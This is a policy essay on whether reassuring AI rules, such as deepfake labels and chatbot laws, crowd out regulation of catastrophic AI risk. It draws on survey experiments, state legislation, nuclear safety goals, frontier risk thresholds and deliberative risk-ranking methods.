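Even when distrust blocks a useful system, a government can try to earn trust or merely to reassure people. The Paris Call seeks independent evaluation partly "to foster the necessary trust" and enable wider adoption. It is reasonable to evaluate systems first and expect trust and adoption to follow, provided the evaluators can publish bad results. A government that mainly wants adoption will be tempted to soften those results, as British ministers did with the scientists' warning about BSE.

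## Whether reassuring rules draw attention away from catastrophic risk

A label on a deepfake is cheap and may comfort people. It could still make a catastrophe more likely if it took the place of a rule or a research programme that would have helped to prevent one. This could happen in four ways:

- **Displaced worry:** people who think more about one danger of AI worry less about the others.
- **Limited capacity:** lawmakers and regulators spend their time on reassurance and have less left for catastrophic risk.
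- **False confidence:** people see that a rule exists, assume somebody has dealt with the danger, and take less care.
- **Spent pressure:** a weak law satisfies voters who would otherwise have demanded a stronger one.

Experiments give little support to the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. It is plausible that lawmakers have too little capacity to handle both reassuring rules and catastrophic risk, but the record of AI bills also fits other explanations. Reassuring rules might also make people feel safer than they are, or reduce the pressure for further action. The best evidence for these two effects comes from cars, websites and climate policy, so both are largely untested for AI.

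### Three experiments with headlines

The more common complaint about distraction is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

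Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about catastrophe, another only about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across the groups. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. Asterisks mark changes that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

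| What participants rated | First experiment to ask | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously, though the rise of 0.31 on a ten-point version of the same question was not significant after correction. The only sign of distraction is a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

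In every group, people thought AI was both more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to cause them. They rated the two as having about equal impact, which is hard to take literally if the catastrophe is human extinction.

These results can't show how a legislature behaves. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but a committee that spends 12 of its 20 hearing days on chatbots has eight left for everything else, even if its members have become more worried about every risk. Reading five headlines is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage and lobbying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the wider debate, accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes is similarly cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks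 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### A finite pool of worry, or of attention?

Climate researchers have been testing for longer whether one worry displaces another. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat makes them worry less about an old one. The COVID-19 pandemic was a good test because it gave nearly everyone a new worry at the same time.

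Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, three of which did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, during a lockdown, 55% called climate change the bigger future threat to the world, and 33% chose COVID-19. School strikes and Australian wildfires between the two surveys may have raised concern about climate change, which could have hidden some loss of concern caused by COVID-19.

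The topics people discussed did change. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. If the number of climate tweets had stayed the same, total traffic would have had to more than double to produce that fall. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As the pandemic took hold, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They suggest that attention may be finite even if worry isn't.

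Other results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review studies in which recessions seemed to reduce concern about climate change, and others in which it rose during the pandemic. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people saw less risk in air pollution in 2022 than before the pandemic, although the researchers had switched from face-to-face to online interviews. The review also describes an experiment more relevant to lawmaking, in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. People may stay worried about a danger and still want the government to deal with something else first.

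A reassuring rule is meant to remove a worry rather than add one. If people had a limited amount of worry, calming them about deepfakes would free some of it for catastrophic risk. If worries about AI instead rise and fall together, calming people about deepfakes might also make them calmer about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the Zurich experiments as evidence that concern about catastrophe does not distract from present harms. The experiments varied warnings rather than reassurance, so they don't show whether reassuring people about one AI risk makes them less concerned about others.

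### Bills, hearings and staff

Legislatures have limited attention, and American states have recently given much more of it to chatbots than to catastrophic risk. The two subjects were close in 2025. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 210 state bills by subject and found that 3.8% concerned chatbots and 2.9% concerned frontier and foundation models. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) counts more than 100 companion chatbot bills introduced and 14 enacted in the first half of 2026. Only a handful of states considered broad frontier laws, and only Illinois was about to enact one.

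Limited capacity would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. President Trump's order against state AI laws named child safety as a subject that federal law should leave to the states, so a chatbot bill was a safer use of a legislator's time than a frontier bill. A frontier law in one large state can also change how a developer behaves everywhere, which gives other states less reason to pass their own.

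In 2025, California and New York became the first states to regulate companion chatbots and the first to pass frontier AI laws. This is some evidence against the theory that regulating chatbots uses up the time legislators need to address catastrophic risk. But both states' legislatures have large staffs and meet for much of the year, and a legislature that meets for only three months may have to choose between the two kinds of law.

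The AI bills that did worst in 2026 were broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of these protections, and Colorado cut back its 2024 law. Chatbot bills may therefore draw attention away from other present harms more than from catastrophic risk.

Whether a new duty takes regulators away from work on catastrophic risk depends mainly on whether it comes with new staff. Suppose an agency has 50 specialists who work a total of 10,000 days a year. A new law requires it to check 2,000 chatbot reports a year, and each takes three days. The checks take 6,000 days, so the agency loses 60% of its capacity for other work unless the law also pays for 30 more people. Even with that funding, the agency may struggle to hire them, though people who can check a chatbot's crisis protocol could not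 necessarily have tested a model for help with biological weapons.

The American unit that assesses new AI models has little capacity to lose. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reports that its officials now answer informally to a White House office. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. None of these sources shows that rules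 on labels or chatbots drew staff away from the centre. The closest precedent is still the EPA, whose spending followed public concern more than its own experts' ranking of risks.

### Does a visible rule make people careless?

Risk compensation means taking less care because one feels protected. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously. He concluded that fewer occupants died but more pedestrians did, with little effect on total deaths. Later research on seat belt laws found much less compensation, or none.

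*Why Do We Not Wear Masks Anymore during the COVID-19 Wave?* looks for this effect in Taiwan. Between two surveys, people became more worried about COVID-19 but less willing to take personal precautions. The paper attributes the drop in willingness to vaccination, but people also came to see the disease as less severe, which might explain the change by itself. A vaccinated person who stops wearing a mask may also be making a sensible adjustment, because the vaccine protects her, whereas it would be a mistake to relax because of a rule that gives no protection.

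Certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. The company behind the seal checked applicants only lightly, and dishonest sites had the most to gain from looking honest. Edelman didn't measure whether visitors became careless when they saw the seal.

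Ordinary people can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe, so any loss of caution would matter most among developers and officials. Suppose a developer's own tests catch 80% of dangerous faults, and a new official test independently catches half. Together they catch 90%, because the official test catches half of the 20% that the developer misses. But if the developer relies on the official certificate and cuts its own testing until it catches only 40%, the two together catch 70%, and the public is less safe than before the official test existed. The official test improves safety if the developer still catches more than 60%. If the certificate involved no real test, any cut in the developer's testing would reduce safety.

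Nobody knows whether reassuring rules draw AI developers' attention away from catastrophic risk. A developer might instead test more carefully because it expects an outsider to check its work. Researchers could find out by comparing how many people developers assign to safety tests, and for how long, before and after an official test becomes compulsory.

### Does a weak law use up the pressure for a strong one?

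The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that many regulatory laws calm the public while organised interests carry on getting what they want. Voters stop paying attention once they see that Congress has acted, while companies keep following the issue and shape how officials enforce the law.

The best experimental evidence comes from climate policy. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that support for a carbon tax fell when people could also choose a mild measure that signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. One of the six experiments involved people who worked in policymaking, and their support fell too. Hagmann and his colleagues think the mild measure gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told participants how little the measure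 would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax.

Researchers could easily run an AI version of the climate experiment by asking people whether they support compulsory testing of dangerous models, and offering half of them a labelling rule as well. If the climate result carried over, a legislator could prevent much of the loss of support for testing by admitting that labels do nothing about catastrophic risk, though sponsors seldom publicize a bill's limits.

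The short history of American frontier AI laws offers evidence on both sides. California's milder law gave New York's governor a respectable alternative to propose when she made legislators drop their ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. But without that law, she might have vetoed the bill altogether.

According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, Illinois's law follows the California and New York requirements but adds mandatory outside audits from 2028. OpenAI endorsed the law, although it had opposed similar efforts. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line in Illinois, Connecticut* reports that Anthropic supported it too. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that California's governor had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September 2026, less than a year after signing SB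 53.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois's experience suggests that it can be one. But these frontier laws are hazard rules, and they give officials information that may justify the next law. A purely reassuring rule provides no such information, so the frontier laws are a favourable test of whether weak laws in general lead to further ones.

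### Fear as a source of support

Public fear might instead push lawmakers towards catastrophic risk. Losing control of AI closely fits the description of a dread risk, since people would not have chosen it, could not stop it and might all die from it. If dread helps to explain why regulators have spent so much on controlling toxins, it could also lead them to spend heavily on controlling AI.

People seem to support spending on what frightens them. *Credible Threat* reports that those who saw a greater threat from coronavirus or climate change were more likely to support government research to reduce it, even after allowing for their politics. Bullock and colleagues found a similar pattern in support for slowing AI development.

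Supporting a law in a survey is much easier than campaigning for one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Bill counts are consistent with this argument. The deaths of two teenagers with names and grieving parents have so far moved more legislatures than the possibility of human extinction. If dread alone drove legislation, we would expect more laws on catastrophe than on companion chatbots.

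Public alarm after a disaster can help pass expensive rules that had no chance before. In 1962 Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. A drug regulation bill that had been struggling in Congress became law within three months, and it required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Thalidomide's main problem was its safety rather than its effectiveness, so the alarm helped pass a bill that legislators had mostly written for other reasons.

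Governments can also act on catastrophic risk without a public outcry. Babwah Brennen notes that the Trump administration, which opposed state frontier laws, had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on national security grounds.

### How California got its frontier law

If public alarm makes costly safety rules possible, it should have helped California's first attempt. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue them. Several leading AI scientists supported the bill, and most large developers opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because he thought that covering only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security."

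Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drafted a milder bill, SB 53. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, the Senate passed it by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

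Americans were worried about AI in both years, so worry alone can't explain why one bill failed and the other, SB 53, succeeded. The clearest difference is that SB 53 required much less of developers. Public worry may well have put both bills on the agenda, and companies may have accepted SB 53 because they feared something stricter. But worry did not get the stricter bill past the governor, and New York's stricter version failed at the same stage. Two states are too few to establish a general pattern, and both governors had reason to fear driving away a valuable industry.

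Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047 also shows how easily people can use the argument about false confidence against a rule aimed at a hazard. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 and, like it, covers only the largest models. If SB 1047 would have given people a false sense of security, SB 53 should give them a greater one, unless hardly anyone has heard of it, which seems likely.

### Rules made in a hurry

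Even people who want strong rules have reason to worry about what frightened legislators will write. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on the psychologist Kim Witte's theory of how people respond to frightening messages. People who think a danger is serious tend to act if they believe they can do something about it. If they see no remedy, they tend to manage their fear instead, by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. The essay suggests that lawmakers who take a danger seriously but see no remedy will put off decisions, pass symbolic measures or propose rules that are too broad.

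This theory has no new data behind it and extends findings about individuals to institutions, which have staff, procedures and elections. Some of the history in the essay is encouraging. Congress could regulate railways without understanding engineering because the harms were visible and it gave the work to a permanent body of experts.

The chatbot laws are a better example of haste, because legislators required reminders before anyone had shown that they help. If that was a mistake, it would be fairly easy to correct, because a state can measure how teenagers fare and change the interval between reminders or drop them.

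It could take years to notice that a rule on catastrophic risk is badly aimed. But waiting for certainty has the same problem, because a decade without a rule could look just as safe. The essay argues for imperfect thresholds that regulators can enforce and revise over ideal ones that never take effect. That is reasonable for a duty to report or test, which does little harm if it turns out to be misplaced and produces evidence for a better rule. The case is weaker for a ban, which could stop useful work without showing how dangerous it was.

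## How regulators can combine measurement with public judgement

Frightened legislators tend to confuse how large a danger is with how much danger people will accept. Measurement can answer only the first question, and only for some hazards. Regulators can separate the two questions by agreeing on a numerical limit in advance, having citizens study the evidence and rank the risks, giving people the facts before writing a rule, or making a rule expire unless it works. Governments have mostly tried these methods on hazards other than AI.

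### A thousandth of everyday risk

American law required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" but didn't define it. Regulators could hardly have quantified it at first, because nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the commission's advisory committee recommended numerical goals shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission adopted the final version of the goals in 1986.

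The goals compare a plant with dangers its neighbours already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. For accidents, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The commission takes the everyday risk of dying in an accident as about 1 in 2,000 a year.
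2. A thousandth of that, 1 in 2 million a year, becomes the goal.
3. Engineers list the chains of failures that could release radiation, estimate how likely each one is, and add up the risk to people living within a mile of the plant.
4. If the total is too high, the commission's staff look for improvements that are worth their cost.

The second step depends on public judgement, because engineers cannot calculate that 0.1% is the right share. Many industry commenters wanted 1%, which would have allowed ten times the risk, but the commission kept 0.1%.

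In 1980 the advisory committee also proposed accounting for the dread of catastrophe by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. One accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as much as about 4,000 accidents that killed one person each. The numerical goals of 1986 contain no such weighting. They limit the risk to each person living near a plant, which can be the same whether 500 people live nearby or 50,000.

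The goals were never regulations, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff used them to develop guidelines for deciding which changes to require at existing plants. One weakness is that if everyday accidents became twice as common, the goal would allow twice the nuclear risk. Another is that deaths from reactor accidents are too rare to test the estimates. The commission therefore also uses a target for a more common event, which is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in every 4,000. Four of the five were outside the United States, so this doesn't show that American plants miss the target, but it is a reason to treat calculated figures with some caution.

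There is little sign that the goals made people trust nuclear power. In Gallup's polls, American support for it fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016 and was back at 61% in 2025, while the goals stayed the same. Few people have heard of them, so they could hardly have reassured many. Their main use is to make officials decide how much risk is acceptable before they see the estimate for a particular plant.

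### Thresholds for advanced AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether AI could have similar limits. A risk threshold sets a maximum for the likelihood and severity of harm, while a capability threshold specifies something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Most AI companies use capability thresholds. The table compares these thresholds and California's SB 53 with limits in older industries.

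| Rule or policy | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A "foreseeable and material" risk |
| Anthropic's policy on known biological and chemical weapons | "Catastrophic damages" | AI can "significantly help" people with basic technical training |

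California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the formal name of SB 53, sets a numerical threshold for severity, at 50 people, but none for probability. The severity threshold was a political choice, and an analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier draft that set it at 100 people. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill used the same limits, including the 50-person figure, for blocking a model.

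The companies' own policies are vaguer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" without a way to measure severity. Several companies also judged their risk relative to competitors. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the best rival's, five rounds of releases can raise the risk by 61% without any company exceeding its limit.

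Even a clearly worded capability threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had come close to some thresholds and that it couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the company can't specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* prefers this honesty to promises the company wouldn't keep, but expresses concern that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their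 own promises.

Adding a probability limit to SB 53 wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the law banned any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, as SB 53 defines the term. One expert puts a model's chance at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in a million. The simple average of their estimates is about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use when estimates differ this much, is about 1 in 32,000, well below the limit. The choice of average would decide whether the company could release the model, and no test of the model could show which average was right.

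Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, but warn that a strict numerical limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Starting with capability thresholds seems right for now. Nuclear regulators had a method for estimating risk for a decade before they settled on a goal, and AI regulators don't yet have a method that experts trust. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see laws like SB 53 as a way to gather the missing evidence.

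### Asking citizens to rank risks

In 1996 *Understanding Risk*, a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, proposed involving the public much earlier. It describes an "analytic-deliberative" process, in which analysts use repeatable methods to answer factual questions, while scientists, officials and affected people discuss what to study and what the results mean. At Yucca Mountain, analysts had estimated how buried nuclear waste would affect health, but a more precise estimate couldn't have addressed two other concerns. Many Nevadans also wanted to know what the waste would do to the local economy, and thought it unfair that a state without nuclear plants should take the whole country's waste.

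The committee admitted that there was little systematic knowledge about which kinds of deliberation work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a procedure that others could repeat and test. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, explain that most earlier ranking exercises had described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had checked whether the results were reproducible. In their method:

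1. Researchers describe each hazard in the same format, including deaths in an average year, the worst case, and how much control people have over their exposure.
2. Participants rank the hazards on their own.
3. They rank the qualities that matter to them, such as deaths or lack of control. Researchers work out what ranking of hazards those answers imply, and participants compare it with their first attempt.
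4. The group discusses the hazards and agrees on a ranking.
5. Participants rank them alone again and may disagree with the group.

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to pupils at an invented school. The average correlation between two people's rankings rose from 0.59 to 0.86 during the exercise.

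In autumn 2012, researchers tried the method on 26 members of the public, who spent five or six hours ranking ten threats to the United States. In the three groups, the average correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.77, from 0.44 to 0.54 and from 0.15 to 0.54, though the smallest increase could easily be due to chance. The table shows how the groups ranked six of the threats.

| Threat | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Rank by expected deaths |
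|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Earthquakes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Terrorist bombings | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Anthrax attack | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Cyberattack | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

These rankings are some of the best evidence on whether people still want dread to count after they have learned the facts. Participants ranked most terrorist attacks below natural disasters. At least 85% considered each measure of damage, such as deaths, while 39% to 69% considered qualities such as lack of control or whether people had caused the hazard. Dread still mattered to many participants, but less than the damage did. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the method with a nationally representative survey and found that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

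The participants were paid volunteers, though, and depended on the researchers' summaries. They also disagreed most about nuclear terrorism, which one group ranked first and another sixth. Some thought it very unlikely because no terrorist had ever done it, and others thought it was bound to happen eventually. The summaries couldn't settle the disagreement because they gave a wider range of estimates for this threat than for any other. A panel on losing control of AI would probably have the same argument. It could find out whether its members disagreed about facts or values, but not how likely loss of control is.

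Panels on AI have had mixed success in getting officials to act. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, asked 36 people in Coventry and Manchester when an AI system should have to explain its decisions. Participants cared more about accuracy than explanations when AI diagnosed strokes, but wanted explanations when it screened job applicants. The regulator drew on their answers in guidance it published the next year. In 2021 a panel of 50 people convened by the Ada Lovelace Institute made 30 recommendations on facial recognition and similar technologies, including new laws and an independent oversight body. The British government began consulting on a legal framework for police facial recognition only in December 2025, and the panel was at most one of many influences. The regulator could use the first panel's answers in guidance it was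 already writing, whereas no official had promised to respond to the second panel.

### When facts calm people

If people are afraid because of a mistake, correcting it may be cheaper than regulating, but it is hard to know which mistake to correct. Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend first interviewing people and letting them describe the risk in their own words, then comparing their beliefs with what experts know, and testing a message on readers before publishing it. When they did this for radon, they found that some people thought the gas would contaminate a house permanently, as they imagined nuclear waste would. These people saw no point in testing for it, and more statistics about lung cancer wouldn't have corrected their mistake.

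Corrections usually make beliefs more accurate. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 Americans and found none that strengthened the false belief. But people may accept a fact and still not act on it. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2014) told parents there was no evidence that the measles vaccine causes autism. Fewer parents then believed that it did, but those who had been most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child, perhaps because they thought of other objections.

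Trust in whoever describes a risk matters most when people can't judge the danger for themselves. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich (2000) found that people who trusted the authorities saw less risk in hazards they knew little about, but trust made little difference for familiar hazards. Most people can't judge an AI model, and a developer's assurances are unlikely to convince the many Americans who distrust AI companies.

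Officials may be more likely to earn that trust by being open about drawbacks than by sounding confident. In experiments on COVID-19 vaccines with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make them more willing, and it lowered their trust. A regulator who tells people the truth about AI should therefore expect some of them to become more afraid, but also more willing to believe later warnings.

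Fischhoff adds that few controversies about risk are only about its size. Accurate crash figures for self-driving trucks, for example, would not address a driver's fear of losing his job to one.

### Rules that expire

When the evidence is weak, a legislature can pass a rule for a limited time and require better evidence before renewing it. It has to decide beforehand what the rule should change, what to compare the results with, and what happens if the rule fails. It also has to take measurements before the rule starts and give the evaluation to somebody who doesn't benefit from the result. A rule meant to reduce harm would have to do so to be renewed. A rule meant to reassure the public might be renewed for reducing fear alone, but its sponsors should have to admit that purpose at the start.

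Most AI laws have weaker clauses. According to the encyclopedia entry *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, California will review SB 53's thresholds every year from 2027. These reviews keep the definitions up to date but don't test whether the law has prevented anything.

An expiry date isn't enough either. The American surveillance law challenged in *Clapper* had one, and Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Legislators don't want to have voted against a security measure shortly before an attack, so renewal is the politically safe choice unless the law specifies what evidence renewal requires.

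A reporting duty can show regulators how a technology is used, but it can miss uses that go unreported, as happened in New Orleans. In 2022 the city let its police use facial recognition to identify suspects in serious crimes, on condition that they reported each use to the council. Politico's analysis of the first year's records found that most searches produced no match and nearly all were for Black suspects. But in 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had also been receiving live alerts from a private camera network and had left them out of their reports to the council.

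A clause that demanded proof of reduced harm within five years would abolish nearly every rule on catastrophic risks, good or bad, because the harm is too rare to measure a reduction in that time. Legislators can instead ask for evidence on an earlier step, such as the share of deliberately planted faults that a developer's safety tests catch. A developer might then get better at finding planted faults without getting better at finding real ones, so outsiders should choose the faults and keep changing them.

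### A city decides on police cameras

Suppose a city council has to decide whether its police may use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in shopping streets. Some residents fear robbery and others fear the cameras.

A numerical goal would limit mistakes. If officers already stop 10,000 innocent people a year, the council could let the cameras add no more than 0.1%, or ten people. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025. At that rate, a city that scanned a million faces a year would have about three false alerts, well within the limit. But eight of London's ten false alerts were for Black people. If Black residents accounted for 2,000 of the 10,000 mistaken stops, their share of the limit would be two a year, and at London's rate the cameras would produce 2.6. The city would exceed that limit even though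 it met the overall one, although it would need several years of data to draw conclusions from counts this small. Copying the nuclear method would also be unfair, because the groups that police already stop by mistake most often would have the highest limit on new mistakes. Setting the same limit per resident for every group would avoid that.

The council can't use the goal to decide whether police should scan crowds at all. To help decide that, it could pick 40 residents by lot, with extra places for groups most likely to suffer from errors. They would study the same evidence and rank possible uses, such as finding a missing child, catching shoplifters or watching a demonstration. They might accept scanning to find a missing child but reject it at a demonstration, even if the error rate were the same. The council should promise in advance to answer each recommendation in public.

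Before it drafts any rule, the city should also ask people what they think the cameras do. If many believe that the police keep every face, but the police delete the ones that don't match, an outside auditor could verify the deletions and tell the public. If people fear that officers will add protesters to the watchlist, and nothing forbids it, the fear is reasonable and calls for a rule against the practice rather than a leaflet.

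Finally, permission should end after three years unless the council votes to renew it. One year would be too short to judge the cameras' effect. If the city has 400 street robberies a year, chance alone typically makes two years' totals differ by about 28, so a 10% fall, or 40 robberies, could easily be luck. Over three years, the same percentage fall would mean 120 fewer robberies, against a typical chance difference of about 49. The evaluators would compare streets with and without cameras, count false alerts, ask different groups how safe they feel, and record attendance at demonstrations. If robberies hadn't fallen but most residents felt safer, the council would have to decide whether that reassurance justified scanning a million faces a year and any fall in attendance at demonstrations caused by the cameras.
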